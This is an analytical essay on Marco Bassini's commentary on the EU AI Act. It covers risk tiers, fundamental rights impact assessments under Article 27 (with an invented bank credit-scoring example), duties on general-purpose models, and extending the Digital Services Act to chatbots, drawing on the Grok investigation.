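# Marco Bassini on the EU AI Act and fundamental rights

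## The AI Act's risk-based structure and Bassini's view of it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, the last in 2030. The Act classifies AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and imposes heavier duties on riskier systems. Marco Bassini, a constitutional lawyer, has followed the Act since it was a draft and has asked whether this structure can protect rights without becoming a paperwork exercise.

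Bassini is Assistant Professor of Fundamental Rights and Artificial Intelligence at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. According to his MediaLaws profile, *Marco Bassini*, he moved there in 2023 after posts at Tuscia University and at Bocconi University in Milan. He holds a doctorate in constitutional and European law, and for over a decade he combined research with practice at law firms in Milan and Rome. His general statements on the Act are all short: *The Global Race to Regulate AI* (1 December 2023), on the draft; *Can EU Digital Competitiveness Survive Global Pressure?* (28 February 2025); *Regulate to Compete?* (2 April 2025); and *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026), a four-page introduction to a journal issue that he edited. He makes his argument about cost in a January 2025 report with two co-authors, and addresses narrower questions in a long law-review article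 and a co-written post.

Three other legal texts come up throughout his work. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, protects freedom of expression and permits restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary for certain aims, such as public safety. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries such as hosting services, social networks and search engines.

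### How the Act sorts AI systems

Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with software it has bought.

Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, count five tiers. The top tier covers practices that the Act prohibits, including manipulating people to circumvent their free will, exploiting a person's age or disability, some forms of social scoring, reading emotions at work or in schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act also prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, unless a court or an independent authority has authorised them in advance to search for victims,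 avert an imminent threat or find people they suspect of certain serious crimes.

Most of the Act's detailed requirements apply to the second tier, high-risk systems. A system can fall into this tier in two ways. The first covers AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already need a safety check by an outside body before sale. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is specific enough to include software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness but exclude software that detects financial fraud. The European Commission may add uses under the existing headings, but a new heading needs new legislation. A provider can also keep a listed system out of the tier if it concludes that the system poses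 no significant risk and documents that judgement.

Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management system, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor performance. Some must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first use.

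General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, have their own rules. These mainly cover transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. A lower tier covers systems that have only transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds no new duties for other systems.

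The Act covers any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and also covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the EU. In April 2025 Bassini pointed out that the Act reaches further than is obvious from its scope clause, because providers of general-purpose models must respect copyright holders' refusals to let their works be used as training data, even where all the training takes place outside the EU and EU copyright law would not otherwise apply. The Act does not cover military, defence, national security or purely personal uses.

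### The treaty bases and the timetable

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act is based on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 allows measures for the internal market, and Article 16 concerns the protection of personal data. Bassini treats this dual basis as reflecting the Act's double aim of creating a product safety framework that also safeguards rights.

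Smuha and Yeung note, however, that Article 114 is the main legal basis and that Article 16 supports only certain provisions on biometric data in law enforcement. They think parts of the Act whose aims have little to do with the market could therefore be open to challenge in court. The amended text of Article 1, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise puts the functioning of the internal market first among the Act's purposes, followed by the protection of rights.

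Those amendments come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", adopted in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Its preamble cites only Article 114, although both bans are meant to protect dignity and children. The timetable is now as follows.

| Duties | Start date | Effect of the 2026 Omnibus |
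|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | None |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Article 50 transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Providers with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
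| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The transparency duties started on time, as ICTRecht's *Heads up! AI Act transparency obligations now in effect* told Dutch businesses in August, but the high-risk duties, which matter most for rights, do not yet apply. An employer who screens job applicants with AI in December 2026 has no high-risk duties under the Act, though data protection and equality law still apply. Some systems will stay exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the high-risk duties start can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

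### Flexibility: the view from December 2023

Bassini wrote his first commentary when negotiations on the Act were close to deadlock. He compared the draft with an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed a month earlier. The draft regulated uses of AI by sorting them into classes of risk, and he warned of "undesirable consequences given its lack of flexibility" while the technology was developing so fast. He gave generative AI as an example. A general-purpose model can be used in many applications, each with its own level of risk, so a scheme that classifies by use has no obvious place for the model itself. He reported that commentators wanted a separate category for such models.

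The final Act addresses that example with separate rules for general-purpose models, but the broader complaint is harder to answer. In their January 2025 report, *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel compare the Act with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both laws take a "risk-based approach", but in different ways. Under the GDPR, an organisation fits its safeguards to the risk of what it does with the data, whereas the AI Act groups systems into risk clusters and fixes the duties for each. The AI Act's method gives firms more certainty, if they can tell which cluster their systems are in, but it adapts more slowly.

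The AI Act's 2024 list of prohibited practices did not mention "nudification" apps. Adding them took a further regulation, and the new ban began to apply twenty-eight months after the Act entered into force. This gives some support to Bassini's point about how slowly the list changes, though two years is quick for EU legislation.

His comparison with the United States has held up less well. He thought the executive order, with its standards and best practices, might have a larger social and economic effect than the Act, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. However, Bassini had also written that such an order was unlikely to achieve much without supporting legislation.

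### Cost and competitiveness: February 2025

By early 2025, Bassini had turned to Europe's place in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just become a prominent competitor, and the new US administration was removing restrictions on AI. The Commission had issued 140 pages of guidelines on prohibited practices, which Bassini saw as the epitome of the contradictions in the EU's approach. The guidelines were meant to reduce legal uncertainty, but he thought they risked "overcomplicating compliance".

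A page count is weak evidence for this, and Bassini gives no example of a firm that the guidelines confused. The European Union's reasons for the 2026 postponement also partly contradict him. It said that compliance had been more burdensome than expected because the national authorities and the standards and guidance for high-risk systems had all been late. Bassini was right that the burden would be a problem, but by this account firms had too little guidance, at least for high-risk systems.

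In the same commentary, Bassini also claimed that EU digital legislation "has significantly underestimated the inherent costs of regulation". This claim rests on the January report, which examines how the Commission predicted the effects of the GDPR, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (a law on the largest platforms), but does not cover the AI Act. Bassini and colleagues find that the Commission seriously underestimated the GDPR's compliance costs, above all for small and medium-sized firms, which cannot absorb them as large platforms can. They also credit the GDPR with reducing legal fragmentation and improving trust. They criticise the Commission's work on the two newer laws for assuming benefits and not analysing the economic effects well enough. Only the GDPR had been in operation long enough to compare prediction with outcome in any detail, so the report documents just one underestimate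 well. It is reasonable to suspect that the Commission also underestimated the costs of the AI Act, but the report does not test this. The journal version by Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel names Bassini as the author of the GDPR analysis, so he knows that part of the evidence at first hand.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, published the January report and the April 2025 commentary. Its members are regulators, companies, institutions and research centres. According to CERRE's *Policy on Transparency and Independence*, membership fees made up 46% of its revenue in 2024, and its other source of income is contributions to research projects. Amazon, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the January report support or input, along with two public bodies. Sponsors may comment on drafts, but the researchers decide what to accept, and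 the report states that the views are the authors' own. Companies that bear the costs of regulation have an interest in research on those costs, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't prove it wrong. The February commentary came from a different publisher, a policy institute at Bocconi.

The best-known opponent of this view is Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University. She coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules that companies and governments elsewhere end up following. Bradford calls the trade-off between digital regulation and innovation a false choice. She argues that Europe lags for other reasons, such as shallow capital markets and a fragmented single market.

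Bassini's answer is that the matter needs "a more in-depth reflection on the demands of global competitiveness", because the EU's place as a significant player is at stake. He wrote that the benefits the EU expected from legislating first had "yet to materialize". This changes the question more than it answers Bradford, whose argument he does not try to refute. Even if she is right that regulation does not cause the lag, Europe could still lose its power to set rules because the leading companies are elsewhere. But her argument would then be a reason to fix capital markets, and it is less clear why it should lead to the "more business-friendly policymaking" that Bassini recommends. He insists that such a policy must remain firmly committed to fundamental rights, but he does not say which duties he would lighten.

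### Product safety and rights: April 2025

Five weeks later, in the most balanced statement of his position, Bassini wrote that the key issue is "how to regulate rather than whether to regulate", and that the EU needs better lawmaking, not necessarily less of it. His main worry here was that compliance would become a box-ticking exercise, because many businesses would struggle to tell whether their systems were high-risk and lacked the human rights expertise to judge the effects. He wanted the Commission to be more precise, but complained that its guidelines added a layer of complexity. He seems to mean that the guidelines are long and still leave the hard cases open, which would make the complaint compatible with his wish for more precision.

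Bassini traced part of the difficulty to the design of the Act, which Almada and Petit, in their 2022 paper on the draft, *The EU AI Act*, described as a "medley" of product safety legislation and fundamental rights protection.

Product safety law and rights law apply different tests. Under product safety law, a manufacturer identifies hazards, reduces them and sells the product once the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems, and a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls it "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Rights law starts from the individual. Whoever interferes with a person's right must show that the interference has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects a small share of qualified applicants, and does so more often for women. A product engineer may ask whether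 the overall error rate is low enough, but a low rate does not settle whether the system discriminated against a particular woman it rejected.

In the final version of *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that the combination can fail if it ignores such structural differences. They organise the problem around the speed of technical change, how a law frames what it regulates, and the tendency of institutions to continue as they began. In another version, they warn that the Act may deliver too little of both safety and rights protection. Smuha and Yeung are harsher, observing that most of the requirements for high-risk systems concern technical functioning and that the Act leaves many critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight.

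Pavlidis reads the Act more favourably. In *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, published in March 2026, he argued that rights work in the Act as legal thresholds and procedural triggers throughout the life of a system. The Act's text supports this claim on classification, since a risk to fundamental rights is one of the things that can make a system high-risk. But crossing that threshold mostly triggers product safety duties, so his point and the critics' can both be true.

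Bassini sides with neither camp outright. He argues that to comply with the Act, firms must meet data protection law and respect European values as well as conform to a product safety framework. He also reports the fear of a "Brussels-side effect", in which a law that protects rights only on paper spreads to other countries. He adds that if this happened, the EU would have isolated itself for nothing.

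### The 2026 introduction

In his latest general statement, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. Connecting the Dots", Bassini says almost nothing about competitiveness. He writes that AI systems, besides being objects of regulation, now form part of the environment in which people exercise their rights, because they stand between people and information and shape decisions about them. He is concerned that expression, privacy, data protection and equality each have their own legal framework, and that this fragmentation may prevent a coherent response.

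Bassini concludes that "regulation alone cannot resolve some deeper and underlying tensions", and that lawyers must go back to the principles behind fundamental rights and to the institutions that put them into practice. Most of the four pages summarise other people's articles, so they are limited evidence of his own views. He also wrote while the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal, and he takes no position on whether to postpone the high-risk duties. His emphasis has changed since 2025, perhaps partly because this piece appeared in an academic issue on human rights, funded by a Dutch government grant, while the earlier pieces addressed policymakers. His worry about box-ticking is still consistent with his call for stronger institutions, because the forms companies fill in protect people only if someone with the power to act on them reads them.

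## Assessing a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess, before first using a system, how it may affect fundamental rights. The Commission's original proposal did not include this duty. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, recounts that the European Parliament proposed the duty for all deployers of high-risk systems, the member states contested it, and the final text applies it mostly to public bodies.

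### What Article 27 requires

Public bodies and private entities that provide public services, such as private hospitals, must carry out the assessment for every high-risk use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other private firms must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. For example, a supermarket chain that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but does not have to assess it under Article 27.

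The assessment has six parts, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* gives in full. The deployer describes:

1. the process in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

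None of the six parts requires the deployer to name a fundamental right. Gill-Pedro argues that these parts are only a minimum. On his reading, a public authority may assess more than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use a system at all, and the system's provider cannot challenge that decision under EU law.

The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update the information if any of the six parts changes. After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, by submitting a completed template. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) point out in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that the Act also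 sets no explicit penalty for breaching Article 27. Deployers do not have to consult anyone either. Parliament's version told them to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, but Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) note in *Governing AI Through Assessment* that the final text omits this requirement.

Many deployers will also need a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Under the 2024 text of Article 27, the new assessment "shall complement" the older one. The 2026 amendments also let deployers refer to the data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino who has developed a widely cited model for the new assessment, rejects the complaint that firms must do the same work twice. In a comment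 on the university's website, he writes that the two assessments overlap only where the system processes personal data and the deployer is also responsible for that data under the GDPR.

However, a deployer that copies an existing data protection assessment into its new assessment can leave other rights largely unexamined. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports Mantelero's finding that data protection assessments are supposed to consider all rights but in practice contain little about any right except data protection.

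The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, must supply the template. So far it has published only a draft, released on 16 November 2026 and open for comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft turns the six parts into questions, and a draft notice explains who must carry out the assessment and when. The office also asked for deployers willing to try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, and the duty now applies from 2 December 2027.

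### Which rights to assess

Bassini made two objections in April 2025, long before the draft appeared. The first was that the Act gives "no specific indication" of which rights a firm must assess. He accepted that the assessment covers the whole Charter, but thought businesses, which lack human rights expertise, would benefit from more precision. Defenders of the assessment also wanted more help for deployers. In the same month, ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, welcomed Article 27 and asked the Commission for guidance on how to apply it.

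Bassini wrote as if the duty applied to high-risk systems in general. Among private firms, Article 27 applies mainly to banks, insurers and firms that provide public services, and banks and insurers already employ compliance staff. Bassini may also have been thinking of providers of high-risk systems, which would make more sense of his remark, but he cites no article. Under Article 9, every such provider must identify and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, which Gill-Pedro calls an "implicit" impact assessment. Some of these providers will be small software companies with no lawyer on staff.

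The Act does give some indication of which rights may be affected. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, are not binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law. Recital 48 lists rights that AI may harm, including human dignity, free expression, workers' rights and the right to a fair trial. Recital 58 warns that credit scoring may discriminate by ethnic origin, gender, disability, age or sexual orientation. Lasek-Markey and Hogan count 23 rights that the Act identifies.

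They do not think the 23 are enough. In their view, AI can affect every substantive right in the Charter, though not all to the same degree, and the Act's wording may understate the range. This is a problem for Bassini's request, because a short official list would give firms the precision he wants but little reason to look for harm to rights not on it. A method for finding the relevant rights in each case would serve better.

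Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, set out the key elements of a model template for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, turned the method into advice for researchers applying for EU funding. The assessor first examines the system and its setting to work out which rights its use could affect. For each right, the assessor considers how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to undo, and then rates the risk to that right as low, medium, high or very high. The assessor chooses measures to reduce the risk, and repeats the assessment as the system or its use changes.

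Mantelero rules out numerical scores and averaging across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. The 2026 advice also gives examples of harm under 35 articles of the Charter, and lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as uses that can affect consumer protection. The advice is not official EU guidance, but Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority has released free software that likewise rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

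This answers much of the first objection, because a firm that follows the method does not have to work through the Charter article by article. It still needs someone who can tell which rights are at stake and whether a harm is grave. At an expert meeting in Vienna in October 2024, Mantelero stressed that the assessment must be expert-based, according to the Politecnico di Torino's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). He and Bassini agree that firms need expertise, but Mantelero treats it as a normal part of the assessment. He also argues that the assessment saves firms money, since they must respect these rights with or without Article 27, and it is cheaper to find a problem before launch than in court.

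A case in banking helps show how much expertise a firm needs. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025) developed their own method and tried it on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that combines conventional machine learning with generative AI. A questionnaire gathers facts about the system and its use. A matrix then combines the severity and probability of harm into a numerical score for each right. The scores make it easier to track a system over time, but readers can take them to be more precise than the judgements behind them. Seven of the ten authors work at the large Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the other three at universities, according to a version of the paper that lists affiliations. A small lender probably could not assemble a team like that.

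Ready-made guides are the obvious substitute. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is meant mainly for public bodies. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in a single document, but at 64 pages it could add complexity, as Bassini said of the Commission's guidelines.

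### Whether the system is high-risk

Bassini also objected that many businesses will struggle to tell whether their system is high-risk, and therefore whether they have these duties.

The most relevant evidence is *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published in December 2025. Researchers interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI. The interviews covered education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits (Riehle, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). FRA warns that the Act's broad definitions of an AI system and of high-risk AI could open loopholes.

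This supports Bassini's premise that the boundary is unclear. He is concerned about firms that want to comply but cannot tell what applies to them, whereas FRA fears a loophole for firms that would prefer not to comply. Clearer guidance would help with both problems, but closing a loophole also requires an authority to check the reasoning of providers who exempt a listed system from the high-risk tier. These providers must register the system, and authorities can ask to see their written assessment. A deployer that buys the system will usually have to rely on the provider's judgement.

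Interviews can reveal the kinds of difficulty people have, but not how many firms misclassify their systems. The five fields also exclude private banking and insurance, so the study provides little evidence about the private firms that Article 27 names most clearly.

EU legislators have since conceded part of Bassini's point. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, they admitted that the definition of a "safety component" was not clear enough for providers to classify their systems, and they narrowed it. But that definition mainly matters for AI in regulated products, which Article 27 does not cover. For the uses in Annex III, the first step is simpler than Bassini suggests, because the list classifies systems by type of use. Mantelero points out that this classification is abstract and that the deployer examines the actual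 context later, in the assessment. Borderline cases are still hard, such as whether a private housing company provides a "public service".

### A bank and a credit-scoring system

Suppose that early in 2028 a bank is about to start using a newly released system to score applicants for personal loans. All figures in this example are invented. The bank expects 40,000 applications a year. It tests the system on 9,000 past loans that the borrowers repaid, 5,400 of them to men and 3,600 to women. The system would have refused 270 of the men (5%) and 360 of the women (10%). Overall, it would have refused 630 good borrowers (7%).

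The bank could fill in the six parts in either of these ways.

| Part | Box-ticking assessment | Serious assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "We use the system for consumer lending, as the provider intends." | The system refuses the lowest scores automatically. Loan officers decide the middle band. |
| Period and frequency | "Continuous use." | 40,000 applications a year, with a review after six months. |
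| People affected | "Loan applicants." | Applicants, especially women with career breaks and recent migrants with short credit histories. |
| Risks | "The error rate is 7%, within the provider's specification. See our data protection assessment." | The system wrongly refuses women twice as often as men, because it treats gaps in employment as a sign of risk. Non-discrimination: high. Consumer protection: medium. Data protection: low. |
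| Human oversight | "Staff supervise the system." | Officers see the reasons for each score and can overrule it. They also recheck a sample of automatic refusals. |
| If harm occurs | "Customers may contact customer service." | Refused applicants get reasons and can have a person decide again within ten days. A named manager can suspend the system. |

Bassini's second objection has little force here. Annex III lists systems that score people's creditworthiness, and under the Act a provider cannot exempt a listed system that profiles individuals, as this one does. The question would be harder if the bank bought a tool that only set the order in which staff read applications.

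His first objection matters more, though not quite for the reason he gives. Recital 58 already mentions gender discrimination in credit scoring, so the bank can find the problem without a longer list of rights. But it needs someone who thinks to split the 7% by sex and knows what to ask next. If 12,000 creditworthy women apply each year, the system will refuse about 600 more of them than it would at the men's rate. To defend this, the bank would have to show that counting employment gaps serves a legitimate aim and is necessary to achieve it. If the system predicts defaults almost as well without that information, the defence is weak. The bank should also check for differences by ethnic origin, which means using sensitive data. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers of high-risk systems may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

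A firm without expertise is more likely to overlook the less obvious rights. One example is the right to an effective remedy, since an applicant can hardly contest a score that the bank itself cannot explain.

Both versions have an entry for each of the six parts. The bank would send either one to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. The supervisor's staff will know credit models well but may have less experience of discrimination law, so they too could lack the expertise that Bassini finds missing in firms. Even the serious version does not guarantee a fair result. Article 27 requires the bank to describe what it will do if a risk materialises, but does not explicitly require it to close the gap between men and women before launch. A woman whom the system refuses would have to rely on equality law for that.

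## Managing the risks of general-purpose models and chatbots

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not specifically cover generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. Bassini (2025) recounts in *Speech without a Speaker* that the member states added special rules to their version of the text in December 2022 and that the European Parliament did the same in June 2023. These additions led to the final Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

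### The duties of model providers

A provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk as the Act defines it.

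Bassini singled out the copyright duty for its reach beyond the EU. EU law generally allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the copyright holder has opted out. It is unclear whether a copyright holder who has opted out could sue in Europe over copying done in, say, Texas. IViR, the University of Amsterdam's institute for information law, lists a 2026 Dutch article on how far the duty extends beyond the EU.

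Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models pose systemic risk. The Act, as quoted by CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, defines this as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach that number in about 29 days. The provider must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

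Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The computing threshold is easy to check, but it measures only the computation used to train the model, not how many people use a chatbot built on it or what they use it for.

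### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these duties into detailed commitments. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from more than a thousand participants, including Bassini. According to Tilburg University's *Selected participant in the drafting of the General-purpose AI Code of Practice*, he worked for the European AI Office on the Code from September 2024 to August 2025. EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, describes him as one of the experts the office selected. Because so many people were involved, it would be a mistake to attribute any particular provision to him.

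Bassini commented on the Code twice during its drafting. In February 2025 he wrote that it might offer "a more flexible approach" than the Commission's long guidelines, but that the success of co-regulation in EU digital law "remains unproven". Under co-regulation, companies and other outsiders help write the detailed rules, supervised by a public authority. In April he expected the Code to matter a great deal to whether the Act protects fundamental rights, but warned that it might make compliance more burdensome. The two comments are compatible because a code is easier to revise than a law but gives companies another document to follow.

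*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a November 2025 book chapter listed by IViR, finds significant omissions and misstatements in the Code, some of which could lead a company that relies on the Code to break the law. If that is right, the Code fails to provide the certainty that would justify its burden. The chapter does not cover the rules on systemic risk. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, and there is still little enforcement by which to judge whether co-regulation works.

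### The gap between the model and the application

In *Beyond Intermediaries*, an April 2026 Verfassungsblog post, Bassini and Andrea Palumbo argue that even a perfect code for models would address only part of the problem. A model is only one component of a generative AI application, and the user interface and other components also affect the risk. The Act's duties on systemic risk, however, apply to the model before anyone builds it into a product.

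Their example is a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm. The model's provider can test how the model responds to prompts about suicide, monitor incidents and add safety filters. But some safeguards have to be in the product. The chatbot may need to show a warning, end the conversation or contact emergency services. Deepfakes pose a similar problem. Training can make a model less likely to produce them, but the application also needs a filter on its output and terms of use that prohibit them.

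Bassini and Palumbo concede that the Act partly fills the gap. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm that spreads along the value chain, so a model provider has to anticipate the products that may use its model. They argue that this cannot replace risk management for the product itself. Other parts of the Act apply to chatbots, including the ban on harmful manipulation and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. However, a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the Act does not require its provider to run a risk management system for the chatbot as a whole.

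The 2026 amendments to the Act changed who supervises chatbots. As CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. A single authority can therefore examine ChatGPT and its model together. But the amendments do not create the product-level duty that Bassini and Palumbo find missing. They look for that duty in the Digital Services Act.

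### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA applies to intermediaries, which transmit or store information that other people provide. A host, such as a social network, is not liable for a user's illegal post if it does not know about the post, or removes it quickly once it does. The law does not require it to monitor everything that users upload. According to Bassini, hosts have this exemption because, unlike publishers, they have no editorial role.

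A host usually gains this knowledge through a procedure called notice-and-action. Suppose someone posts on a forum that a named shopkeeper sells stolen goods. The shopkeeper reports the post and explains why it is illegal. If the notice is clear enough, the forum can no longer claim it didn't know about the post, and it must act or risk liability. Hosts deal first with reports from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with recognised expertise.

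Under the DSA, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have additional duties once the Commission designates them as very large. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but the duties it imposes are different.

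| | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of very large online platforms and search engines |
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Meaning of systemic risk | A risk specific to the model's high-impact capabilities that can spread along the value chain | No definition, but four categories: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and security; and gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being |
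| What the provider examines | The model | The design, functioning and use of the service |

The self-harm example closely fits the last DSA category. It could also fall under the AI Act's definition, which mentions public health, but only if the risk comes from the model's capabilities.

### The Grok case

The Commission's investigation of Grok shows where the DSA applies to chatbots and where it may not. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in AI chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual positions. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that circulated on X.

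X is a very large online platform, so the Commission could open an investigation under the DSA. Bassini and Palumbo point out that this power covers a platform that integrates a chatbot, but not necessarily the chatbot itself. If a separate app had produced the same images, the Commission might have had no case under the DSA. Bassini and Palumbo call it paradoxical to apply the DSA's duties to a chatbot inside a social network and exempt one that people use on its own.

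The case also gives reason to doubt how much the DSA would achieve if it did apply. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. The investigation still had no outcome in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new provisions on AI or should enforce the ones it has. Her question also applies to Bassini's proposal, because extending the DSA to more chatbots would mean relying on more companies to decide honestly what belongs in their own risk assessments.

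### A burden paired with a benefit

Bassini describes the proposal as a "carrot" and a "stick". Chatbot providers would gain the liability exemption, but they would have to operate notice-and-action procedures for illegal output, and the largest services would also have to meet the DSA's duties on systemic risk.

In his 2025 article, Bassini gives two main reasons for offering the benefit. The first is that generative AI makes mistakes that its provider neither knows of nor controls in advance. Engineers would learn from user reports what to correct, and many disputes would end before they reached a court. He draws here on Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who had proposed notice-and-action for generative AI in 2023. The second reason is competition. Large companies can afford lawsuits over false or illegal output, but the risk may keep startups out of the market. Bassini acknowledges the objection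 that large technology companies already dominate AI, whereas today's giants did not yet exist when the United States gave internet companies broad immunity in 1996.

Exempting providers until they receive a notice could also leave people harmed by the output with nobody to sue. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a named job applicant was convicted of fraud, and the applicant loses the job. If a person had posted the same claim on a forum, the forum might be exempt, but the applicant could still sue the person who wrote it. Here the employer only asked a question, and the provider would be exempt for the first false answer. The applicant may never learn of that answer, because the conversation was private. Once a notice arrives, the provider has to stop the model from making the same claim in other words, which is harder than deleting a post.

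The exchange also works less well for small companies. In their Verfassungsblog post, Bassini and Palumbo expect the approach to be "particularly beneficial" for operators below the threshold for designation. But those operators would receive the exemption without the duties on systemic risk, which start at 45 million users. A small company with a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers would have to handle notices of illegal content, but not assess the risk of self-harm. Bassini and Palumbo set out to close this gap, so a purpose-made regime would need a different threshold, perhaps based on the kind of use.

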